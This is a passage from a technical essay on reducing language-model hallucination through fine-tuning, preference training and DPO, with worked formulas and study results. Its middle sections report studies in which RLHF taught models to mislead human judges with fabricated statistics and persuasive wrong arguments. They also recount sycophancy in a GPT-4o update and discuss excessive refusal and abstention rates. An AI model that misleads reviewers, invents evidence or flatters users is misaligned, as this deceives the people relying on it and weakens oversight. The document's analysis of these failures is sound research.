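The irrelevant passages are useful because each resembles the right one, and passages on an unrelated topic, such as the weather, would be too easy to ignore. A model that confused capital expenditure with research would answer $4.5 million, one that used the wrong year would answer $3.3 million, and one that used the wrong company would answer $9.1 million.

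For the abstention version, the developer replaces the relevant passage with an irrelevant one. If the passage were only removed, the model could learn to abstain whenever it is given four passages. The target answer becomes: "The supplied passages do not give Northmere's research and development expense for 2025, so I cannot calculate the increase. The 2024 annual report gives $41.7 million for 2024."

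This answer doesn't claim that the expense failed to rise or that Northmere did no research. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) calls an unsupported claim of that kind a premise denial. It tested models with questions about additions to the game Minecraft that were newer than the supplied documents. Asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B replied that it was not a recognised item and would give no protection, when in fact it gives four points of protection. A model could make the same mistake when asked about a company's newly acquired subsidiary.

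Too many abstention examples would teach the model to refuse questions it could answer. In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) varied the proportion of these examples from 10% to 30% while training a banking assistant, and found that 22% worked best. Above 26%, the assistant failed to answer many more questions that it should have answered. The 22% appears to be the ratio of abstention examples to all other examples, since abstentions make up 18% of the total in the paper's table of training data.

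They also generated 16,773 training questions from company filings. A model wrote questions about passages of 400 to 600 tokens, then shortened the questions to resemble what customers type, such as "min credit score for mortgage". Each prompt included three to seven irrelevant passages on similar topics. The position of the relevant passage varied because models tend to give more weight to the beginning and end of a long prompt.

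### Cleaning the example answers

Generated examples can be written to match their documents, but answers that professionals wrote for other purposes often contain statements the documents don't support. A doctor writing to a patient may draw on an unrecorded conversation or a test result from another part of the file. If the training prompt includes only one note, the model learns to add details that are missing from it.

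Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, measured how common such statements were in 100 summaries that doctors at a Boston hospital had written for patients. Each summary was paired with the doctor's brief account of the hospital stay. Two sixth-year medical students working in a hospital separately marked every unsupported, contradicted or incorrect statement, then settled disagreements by discussion. They treated the account as the only source of truth about the patient, but allowed general advice such as taking medicines as prescribed.

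They marked 286 hallucinations, nearly three per summary. These included 52 unsupported medical conditions and 35 unsupported times. Only 15 contradicted the account. Hegselmann and colleagues stress that most of these statements should not count as errors by the doctors, who often had information from elsewhere. The researchers made the cleaned training set by removing or replacing the marked statements by hand.

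They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on either the 100 original summaries or the 100 cleaned ones. They used GPT-4 without fine-tuning, with either five examples in its prompt or none. The same two students then marked 20 new summaries from each version without knowing which model had written them.

| Model and examples | Hallucinations per summary | Missing key facts per summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 |
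| Llama 2 70B, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 |

Cleaning the training summaries reduced Llama's hallucinations by 40% without causing it to omit more key facts. In one case, the model trained on the original summaries generated an instruction to increase the patient's metformin to 1,000 mg twice a day, which the source account did not support. The model trained on the cleaned summaries generated an instruction to continue the patient's medicines as before, but both outputs wrongly included advice to take antibiotics at home.

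The evidence for such a large effect is thin. The number of hallucinations varied widely between summaries, and if the two sets of 20 are treated as independent samples, the difference for Llama is only about 1.5 times its standard error. The two students agreed on only 59% of their marks on generated summaries before discussing them. The difference for GPT-4 was six hallucinations in total. GPT-4 did about as well with no examples as with cleaned ones, so cleaning may help a strong model mainly by keeping it from learning to hallucinate from the examples.

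A larger training set wouldn't fix the problem, because the extra summaries would contain unsupported statements too. At the rate the students found, 20,000 summaries would contain about 57,000 of them. Hegselmann and colleagues also trained another model, LED, on 20,942 uncleaned summaries. The students gave its summaries a median of three out of five for consistency with the source, the same as the doctors' own summaries. Llama scored four after training on 100 summaries that the researchers had cleaned and edited for style. Llama is also much larger and newer than LED, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cleaning. But Llama could already write summaries before this training, and a few hundred consistent examples may be enough to train it to leave out unsupported statements.

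The other reason to keep the set small is the labour of marking it. Marking the 100 doctor-written summaries took each student 36 hours, including discussion, so at that rate 20,000 would take each of them 7,200 hours. GPT-4 could not replace the students, because even with its best instructions it found only about a fifth of the hallucinations in these summaries, and only a fifth of what it flagged was correct. Automatic cleaning may be more practical now. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) describes PHANTOM, a test of detecting hallucinations in answers about company filings. Fine-tuning substantially improved a 7-billion-parameter detector on this test, but detection still became less accurate as the documents grew longer.

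### Training the retriever as well

A developer can also use domain data to train the retriever, the program that selects the passages. *Leveraging the Domain Adaptation of Retrieval Augmented Generation Models for Question Answering* (Rakin, Shibly and colleagues, 2024) compared five systems for answering hotel customers' questions. All five searched the same 50,139 passages, and four had some training on hotel data.

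People judged each system's answers to 100 questions. For ninety of these, the researchers had inserted false or contradictory information into the relevant passages to see whether the systems would follow the passages. The other ten had no answer in the collection.

| System | Hallucinated or irrelevant | Fully correct | Supported, but ambiguous or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hotel training | 29 | 40 | 20 |
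| Fine-tuned on questions and answers | 23 | 26 | 49 |
| Separately trained retriever | 20 | 22 | 52 |
| Retriever and answering model trained together | 15 | 18 | 61 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, a different way of combining passages | 26 | 18 | 55 |

Rakin and colleagues conclude that domain training significantly reduces hallucinations in every system. The best system halved them, but it also gave fewer than half as many fully correct answers. A hotel that tracked only hallucinations would choose it, although many guests would get vague or partial replies. The difference between 29 and 26 is too small to mean much with 100 questions.

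The systems hallucinated on all ten questions that had no answer. None of the training described in the paper included abstentions, so better retrieval could not help with these questions. *GRACE* (2026) argues more generally that training methods for retrieval systems typically overlook questions that the documents can't answer.

### Questions about company filings

Company filings are a hard test of whether a model can stay within its sources. A US annual report, or 10-K, typically runs 100 to 300 pages, according to *Enhancing Financial Report Question-Answering* (2026). The model has to find the right table, year and unit, and often has to calculate an answer that the filing doesn't state.

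Fine-tuning a model on financial language without teaching it to stay within supplied documents can make it invent figures far more often. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) trained Mistral 7B on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing, then had the original and fine-tuned models summarise 120 texts that contained no amounts of money. The original model invented an amount in 0.8% of its summaries, and the fine-tuned model did so in 96.7%. Further training on financial questions and calculations left the rate at 90%, although training on calculations alone had improved the model's arithmetic.

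Many of the invented details were stock phrases. Across all 240 test texts, "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the first fine-tuned model's summaries, and "USD 1011 million" appeared in half of the second's. The models had apparently learned that financial summaries contain such figures, much as models in the previous section learned the form of answers they didn't know. Results for texts that contained amounts are less reliable, because the automatic detector also flagged figures that the original model had copied correctly.

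Katerenchuk and colleagues had better results with training examples that included documents and abstentions, but the benefit was mixed. They tested their assistant on 258 banking questions against GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 12B, the model it was built from.

| Model | Answer quality, out of 10 | Citation quality, out of 100 | Balance of correct and attempted answers (F1) | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
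| Gemma 3 12B | 5.70 | 80.2 | 0.964 | 4.3% |
| Fine-tuned assistant | 6.21 | 73.1 | 0.936 | 12.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.72 | 70.8 | 0.900 | 20.2% |

The fine-tuned assistant scored higher than the original model for answer quality but lower on citations and F1. Katerenchuk and colleagues call the original's 4.3% abstention rate unsafe and GPT-4.1's 20.2% excessive. Whether they are right depends on how many of the questions had no answer in the documents. The researchers worked for companies that sell banking software, and they report that more than 40 financial institutions use the assistant. They also report that the share of queries it resolved rose by 7.1 percentage points, but this does not measure hallucination.

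Another approach is to check the answer after the model has written it. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model to split answers into claims and compare each claim with the source filing. For calculated figures, the system identifies the formula, takes the inputs from the tables and repeats the calculation. It then rewrites claims that fail these checks. On FinQA, a set of questions about company earnings reports, 18.6% of GPT-4o's claims were hallucinations when it used a standard retriever. Better retrieval reduced this to 11.3%, and the full system reduced it to 3.6%.

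The checks removed unsupported claims but hardly changed accuracy. GPT-4o got 75.8% of answers right with the better retriever, and the full system got 75.1%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may start with fewer errors.

### Missing, conflicting and misread sources

A model trained to rely on documents still depends on the retriever to find them. In Thakur and colleagues' test, the retriever missed the passage used to write the question in 9% of answerable cases. If a firm's retriever fails this way on 90 of 1,000 questions and its model abstains on 60 of those 90, the other 30 answers will lack support, even if the model reads every other passage perfectly.

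More searching doesn't necessarily help. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models in 40 set-ups, running some models with reasoning both on and off. Retrieving five passages once made models significantly better at declining questions they couldn't answer in 38 of the 40 set-ups. Allowing up to two more searches made them significantly worse at this in 30, while average accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Extra passages on related subjects may give a model more material for a plausible guess. Larger and newer models were no better at declining such questions, so a firm can't assume that its next upgrade will solve the problem. Instructing models to answer only from the supplied text also has a drawback, because it made them decline many questions they could have answered.

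Sources can also disagree, because companies sometimes restate earlier figures. Northmere's 2024 report might give research expense of $43.0 million, while its 2025 report gives $41.7 million for the same year. A model that took each year's figure from that year's report would calculate an increase of $5.2 million instead of $6.5 million, even though it cited both reports accurately. Guo and colleagues' system uses the most recent filing and flags the conflict. This is a sensible default, but an investor who wants to know what the company told the market in 2024 needs the older figure. Restated figures accounted for 31% of the correct claims that the system wrongly flagged.

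A faithful answer also repeats any error in its source. In the hotel test, an answer could count as supported because it matched the false information in the altered passage. The accuracy of a model trained this way therefore depends on the people who maintain its documents.

The last kind of failure is misreading the right document. Guo and colleagues found that calculated figures had the highest hallucination rate of any type of claim, at 28.4%. General-purpose checkers also failed on ratios and margins even when they had the right passage, because the mistake was in the reasoning. In one of Li and Liu's examples, a fine-tuned model's summary replaced the source's growth figure of 142% with figures between 11% and 14%. Citing the filing would make such a summary look more trustworthy.

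Repeating the calculation helps only if the retrieved passages contain the inputs. Guo and colleagues had 24 financial analysts use their system for four weeks on 1,847 queries. The analysts reported 27 hallucinations that the system had missed, and more than half involved calculations whose inputs were outside the retrieved passages. The system may have missed more, since the analysts could report only the errors they noticed.

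### What a deployment report has to disclose

Companies often summarise the result in one percentage. *Reducing Hallucinations in Domain-Specific LLMs via LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), a production case study from June, reports that fine-tuning on 12,000 domain documents reduced hallucination rates by 22% relative to Llama 3.1 8B. Its abstract doesn't give the rates themselves, so they could have fallen from 50% to 39% or from 5% to 3.9%. If each model were tested on 500 questions, the first drop would be clear evidence of improvement, but the second would mean about 20 errors instead of 25, which could easily be chance.

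A reader also needs to know what counted as a hallucination, whether the rate is per answer or per claim, and who judged the answers. The report should give accuracy and abstention rates for both models, because a model can hallucinate less by answering fewer questions. Both models should receive the same retrieved documents. Otherwise, readers could mistake an improvement in retrieval for a benefit of fine-tuning, as the FinQA results show.

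The comparisons should use the same baseline. The case study compares hallucinations with Llama 3.1 8B but costs with GPT-4, so a buyer can't tell whether the cheaper system hallucinates more than the GPT-4 system it would replace. The abstract also reports a 31% improvement in "retrieval precision", measured with a faithfulness score. Retrieval precision is the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, and it could improve while the system's answers became less faithful.

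## Learning from human preferences

Writing or cleaning expert answers is slow, as the study of hospital summaries showed. Human feedback training takes less work from reviewers, who often only have to choose the better of two answers. It also trains the model on both good and bad answers. Its effect on hallucination depends on whether reviewers notice false statements in the answers they compare.

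### From comparisons to scores

OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, established the usual procedure (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers they had written to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, which gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used reinforcement learning to make the fine-tuned model produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

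To turn comparisons into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, and r(x, y) is the score of answer y. The formula depends only on the gap between the scores, so it equals σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) converts any number into a probability.

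Suppose a lawyer asks for a filing deadline. One answer confidently gives the wrong date, and the other gives the right date but advises checking an exception. If the wrong answer scores 1.2 and the right one 0.8, the gap is 0.4, and the formula predicts that the wrong answer will win about 60% of comparisons.

The reward model learns its scores by reducing the loss

loss = −average of ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

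where y_w is the answer the reviewer preferred and y_l is the one the reviewer rejected. With the scores above, the loss is 0.51 when a reviewer picks the wrong date and 0.91 when a reviewer picks the right one. If reviewers pick the wrong date 60% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. A reward model with these scores has therefore learned its task correctly. More comparisons by the same reviewers would measure the gap more precisely, but the wrong answer would still score higher. If reviewers chose the right date 90% of the time, it would instead lead by ln 9, or about 2.2.

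OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models trained on some contractors' preferences predicted those of the others 69.6% of the time, about as well as the contractors' disagreements allowed. These figures don't measure how often the preferred answer was true.

### Scoring well without drifting

In the last step, the developer adjusts the language model to make this quantity as large as possible on average:

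r(x, y) − β × ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives it. β sets the size of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another.

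The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from answers like those of the starting model, and its scores may be unreliable for very different text. The penalty also stops the language model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also mixed in some of the original pretraining text, because scores on several standard language tests fell without it.

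Rafailov and colleagues give the probabilities that maximise this objective:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives the wrong deadline 30% of the time and the right one 70%. The table shows what the best-scoring model would do.

| Model | Wrong deadline | Right deadline |
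|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 70% |
| After training, β = 1 | 39% | 61% |
| After training, β = 0.2 | 76% | 24% |
| After training, β = 0.1 | 96% | 4% |

With β at 0.1, a 60% preference for the wrong answer among reviewers raises the model's rate of giving it from 30% to 96%. Further training would not improve the result, because both answers are now worth 1.08 after the penalty. If the right answer had scored 1.2 and the wrong one 0.8, the same training would have cut the wrong answer from 30% to under 1%. Real training stops short of this theoretical result, but the example shows that training can greatly enlarge a small bias among reviewers.

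### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization reaches the same goal with less machinery. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, explains that a reliable reward model is hard to train and that a poor one can badly affect the final model. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the problem by rearranging the last formula to express the score in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

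r(x, y) = β × ln[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β × ln Z(x)

Nobody can practically calculate Z(x), because it covers every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Substituting the difference into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −average of ln σ(β ln[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)])

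The symbols have the same meanings as before. At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of winning. For the model in the last row of the table, which gives the wrong deadline 96% of the time, the expression inside σ is 0.1 × (1.16 + 2.84), or 0.4. The wrong answer then has a 60% chance of winning, which matches the reviewers' choices. In this example, DPO and the reward model lead to the same bad result because they learn from the same comparisons.

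DPO also gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the opposite order to the reviewer. This is useful when the reviewer is right, but if the reviewer chose an invented citation over an honest "I don't know", and the model's probabilities had come to favour the honest answer, DPO would train the model especially strongly towards the invented citation.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable in training than reinforcement learning. DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, whereas reinforcement learning has to keep generating and scoring new answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding short conversations, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. These tests were not designed to measure hallucination.

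### Which stage helped InstructGPT

InstructGPT is the best-known evidence that human feedback training reduces hallucination. OpenAI's contractors checked outputs on closed tasks, such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But InstructGPT had also undergone supervised fine-tuning, so the difference reflects both stages of training.

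OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the company's announcement of the models in January 2022, has a table that separates them.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made up information on closed tasks | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

On closed tasks, supervised fine-tuning produced all of the improvement, and training on human feedback then more than doubled the rate of invented information. InstructGPT's rate was 17.2% in the announcement and 21% in the paper, compared with 7.8% for fine-tuning alone. The paper's comparison combines models of different sizes, so the average may hide differences between them.

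The contractors nevertheless preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the largest model with fine-tuning alone in 73.4% of comparisons. One reason may be that, during the model's training, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first when their criteria conflicted. Under those instructions, a fuller answer with an unsupported detail could well have won. OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final tests.

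Human feedback training reduced faithfulness to supplied documents in one test, but it produced the whole gain in truthfulness on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. When Ouyang and colleagues told the models to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, InstructGPT tended to give truthful but uninformative replies, while GPT-3 was worse at following the instruction.

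The closed-task result also covers only part of customers' use of the models. Summarising, extracting information and answering questions about a supplied text made up about 9% of the prompts that the contractors sorted by use. Open questions, which the model had to answer from memory, made up 12.4%. A hospital that wants summaries of patients' notes should care most about the closed tasks, and the model with fine-tuning alone was better on those. All these models are several generations old, so the lesson that still applies is to test the model after each stage of training.

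### Errors that reviewers do not see

Comparing answers is cheap partly because reviewers don't have to look anything up. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how much false statements affect people's ratings. They gathered 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by people and the rest by four models. One group of online workers rated each text's overall quality from 1 to 5, and another marked whether it contained any of ten kinds of error.

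The researchers then calculated how much each kind of error lowered the quality rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, far more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the supplied text. Training on such ratings would therefore discourage refusals more than false statements, creating the incentive to guess described earlier. The study did not test this directly, since the refusals were failures to do ordinary tasks rather than admissions that the model lacked an answer.

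A second experiment tested whether a confident tone hides errors. Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made models write either assertively or cautiously, then had workers rate 1,500 outputs. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully marked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error. The workers missed many factual errors, especially in the assertive answers. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written with no added instruction, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

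Ratings of assertiveness and quality rose together, with a correlation of 0.68. The correlation can't show whether confidence made answers seem better or better answers seemed more confident. The hidden instructions are stronger evidence because the researchers chose the tone themselves. However, the people who proposed the idea also estimated the true error rates, and they acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased.

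These workers judged only finished answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) examined what happens when training rewards a model for winning people's approval. They trained Llama 2 7B to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and to argue for its choice. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to write programs.

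For the reading questions, the researchers used two reward models. One learned from public votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. The other learned from people who had no time limit when judging arguments about the same kind of question. For programming, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available, because they had noticed that people usually checked a program with a few simple tests.

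Thirty-five experienced readers and ten programming students then judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions for each task. They had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. The table gives the change in how often they accepted the model's outputs, and the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after |
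|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, public votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, untimed judgements | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the models' actual correctness. The judges put in at least as much effort after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs. The comparison included only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it missed does not explain why the judges accepted more wrong outputs.

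Fabricated evidence was part of the explanation. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before training and more convincing afterward. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and the judge wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model also argued more consistently, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, so a lawyer who checks a brief by looking for contradictions would have more trouble with the trained model.

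This is good evidence that training for approval can make errors harder to find, though not that it always does. The models were small, the time limits were short, and people only marked outputs right or wrong. Wen and colleagues suggest that more detailed feedback might work better.

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested a broader set of models, from OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience research project, on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. Each model family included early models and larger ones that developers had refined, for example by fine-tuning or human feedback. The early models often avoided questions. The refined ones were more accurate overall, according to OODA Loop's *bigger ai chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense*, but wrong answers made up a larger share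 of the responses that were not accurate.

That share is calculated like AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate, so it can rise even when users encounter fewer errors in total. Zhou and colleagues also had people sort answers into correct, incorrect and avoided. According to Nature's news report on the study, participants mistook wrong answers for correct ones roughly 10% to 40% of the time, on both easy and hard questions. Schellaert concluded in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that user supervision is not the solution.

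The study does not show how much of the change came from human feedback, because the refined models also differed in size and other training. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar problems in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but selected examples can't show how often the problems occur. Developers have since shown that refined models can abstain, as OpenAI did with gpt-5-thinking-mini.

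### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

People also tend to favour answers that agree with them. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can cause hallucination. A lawyer might ask a model to confirm that a judgment supports her argument when it does not. If the model agrees and describes a holding the court never made, she may rate the answer highly because it is the one she hoped for. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Sharma and others that training on preferences can make a model more sycophantic at the expense of truthfulness.

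On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the failure in a May post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

According to that account, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI said that a thumbs-down is often a useful sign that something has gone wrong, but it believed that users' ratings had probably amplified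 the problem because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's automatic tests had not revealed the problem, and the users who tried the update in a limited trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it launched the update based on the other results. It later called this the wrong decision.

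OpenAI's account is valuable because companies rarely explain such failures in detail, but OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings. The episode also concerned agreement and flattery more than false facts. It is relevant to a company that wants to train its assistant on customers' ratings because both the training signal and the trial depended on whether users were pleased. Such a trial is unlikely to catch an answer that pleases users because it is wrong.

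### Experts, more time and access to sources

An obvious response is to hire better reviewers. Hosking and colleagues recommend using a selected group of people with training and incentives to be accurate, or assigning several reviewers to each answer. The GPT-4o episode offers some support for better reviewers, since expert testers sensed a problem that had not shown up in the ratings. Experts can also recognise errors that other people can't, such as a drug dose that is plausible but too high.

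Experts don't always check. A law firm partner who knows the field well may still approve a citation to an unfamiliar case without opening it. The financial analysts who tested Guo and colleagues' system in 2026 caught hallucinations that its checks had missed, but nobody knows how many the analysts missed. The two medical students who marked the hospital summaries often disagreed, even though they had the source documents and no three-minute limit.

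More time helps only if reviewers use it to work out the correct answer. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the model trained with the reward based on untimed judgements still misled people. It raised their acceptance of wrong answers about as much as the model trained with the reward based on quick public votes. The untimed reviewers had judged arguments written by people or GPT-4, so they had not seen the misleading arguments that the model later learned to produce.

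A further experiment suggests that reviewers' time is better spent determining which answer is right than judging which argument is more persuasive. Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their outputs were correct. For the reading questions, groups of three to five people had worked out the right answers with no time limit. Models trained this way became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

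Giving reviewers access to sources has similar limits. The readers in that study had the passage, but three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully. *Search Arena* (Miroyan et al., 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on answers from models that could search the web. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not support the claims. Adding links may therefore make a fabrication more persuasive unless the reviewer has to open them.

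A source is much more useful when it settles a specific question. In 2026, Hu and colleagues tested ways to detect a small model's errors about pairs of similar scientists. Checking its answers against both scientists' profiles detected the errors almost perfectly, while looking for signs of uncertainty worked little better than chance. Checking a legal argument or a discharge summary takes more judgement than choosing between two scientists, but a reviewer can likewise find the passage that decides each claim before rating the answer.

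At the students' pace of about 22 minutes per summary, however, checking two answers to each of 33,000 prompts would take one reviewer nearly 24,000 hours, or around 12 years of full-time work. A developer could instead check a much smaller set of answers and build preference pairs from the facts, or use software to reward answers that it can verify. If the developer still relies on ordinary comparisons, it should at least tell reviewers to reject any answer with an invented source, however well it reads, and let them mark both answers as unacceptable. Otherwise, when both answers contain a fabrication, the reviewer has to choose one, and training will make that fabrication more likely.

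## Learning from professional corrections and fact labels

When a doctor chooses the better of two discharge summaries, the developer learns which one she preferred but not why. The rejected summary may have contained a false diagnosis, left out a medicine or had a worse layout. The developer can instead ask her to mark any wrong statement and correct it. This also requires her to look for errors, which an ordinary comparison doesn't.

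Professionals can mark a passage and give a reason, edit the text themselves, or label each statement as true or false. Developers can use an edited text as an example answer for supervised fine-tuning, or pair it with the original draft and train the model to prefer the edited version. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes both uses, and a third in which the developer rewards drafts that need less editing. The amount of editing is a poor measure of how serious an error is, since correcting a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg adds one character and moving a section can change hundreds.

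### A deleted finding becomes a preference pair

Suppose a model summarises a hospital stay and includes a made-up pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). The clinician deletes the sentence about it and signs the note.

| Part of the pair | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The patient's notes, including an X-ray report of pneumonia and no effusion, with a request for a summary |
| Rejected answer: the model's draft | "The patient had pneumonia in the right lung. The X-ray also showed a small pleural effusion. She went home on oral antibiotics." |
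| Preferred answer: the clinician's version | "The patient had pneumonia in the right lung. She went home on oral antibiotics." |

DPO trains the model to make the second version more probable relative to the first. The opening sentence has no effect because it is identical in both versions, so its probabilities cancel out. The last sentence is a problem because the model can lower its loss by making "She went home on oral antibiotics" less probable after a mention of an effusion, which does nothing to stop the model from inventing the effusion.

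Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, tried to focus training on the error itself. They replaced each answer's log-probability in the DPO loss with a weighted sum,

Σ w × ln p(token | the tokens before it)

where w is 1 for text involved in the error and γ for everything else. Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 ignores all text except the error. In the example, γ = 0 leaves only the invented sentence s, and the loss becomes

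−ln σ(−β × ln[π(s) / π_ref(s)])

With β at 0.1, lowering the probability of that sentence from 20% to 2% reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.58.

The pair doesn't record why the clinician deleted the sentence. If the X-ray had shown a small effusion that needed no treatment, she might have cut the sentence to save space, and the same pair would train the model to omit true findings. Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, warn that developers don't know whether a user has corrected an error or expressed a personal preference.

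Yao and colleagues studied real edits to notes that software had drafted from doctors' conversations with patients. Users changed only about 6% of the text on average, so a method that penalises the whole rejected draft mostly penalises acceptable words. The researchers instead added −ln(1 − p) to the loss for each token the user removed, and −ln p for each token the user kept or added, where p is the model's probability for that token. They trained on 1,279 short extracts from 70 notes. In a test on GPT-2, a very small early model, this method produced summaries slightly closer to the users' versions than DPO did. They measured closeness by overlap in wording, which is only loosely related to hallucination.

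Marking a passage takes less effort than rewriting it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had people highlight what they liked and disliked in answers about a supplied document, and tick their reasons. Llama 3.1 8B, which had written the answers, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each new version formed a preference pair with the one before it, so 277 answers gave 1,303 pairs. Reviewing two answers this way took 455 seconds on average, only 9% longer than choosing between them.

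People preferred the resulting model to one trained on ordinary comparisons. It scored 169 Elo points higher, equivalent to winning about 73% of head-to-head comparisons, but the margin of error ran from 4 to 247 points. Most of the gain remained when CH-Wang and colleagues used just one pair per answer, the original and the final rewrite. They measured overall preference, so it is unclear whether the model hallucinated less. A program checked that each rewrite changed a single passage, but not that the new text was true.

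### Earlier scans that the model never received

Radiologists often compare a new X-ray with older ones and use words such as "unchanged" and "worsened" in their reports. A model trained on these reports uses the same words even when it is given only one image. Banerjee and colleagues tried to stop a model built on Llama 2 7B from doing this.

The preference data came from 19,806 chest X-ray studies whose reports probably mentioned an earlier scan. GPT-4 classified each line of a report by how much it depended on that scan, using instructions that radiologists helped write. It changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present", for example, and deleted lines such as "Cardiac size is unchanged", which don't reveal whether the heart is a normal size. The original report became the rejected answer and the edited one the preferred answer.

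The table compares the model before and after different kinds of training. The researchers counted mentions by searching for keywords in reports on 1,383 studies. A radiologist or trainee radiologist separately looked for clinically significant errors in reports on 33 studies.

| Further training | Lines per report mentioning an earlier scan | Reports with such a line | Reports with a major error |
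|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 51.6% | 64% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 61% |
| DPO, all text weighted equally (γ = 1) | 0.42 | 27.4% | 64% |
| DPO, other text at half weight (γ = 0.5) | 0.28 | 20.9% | 85% |
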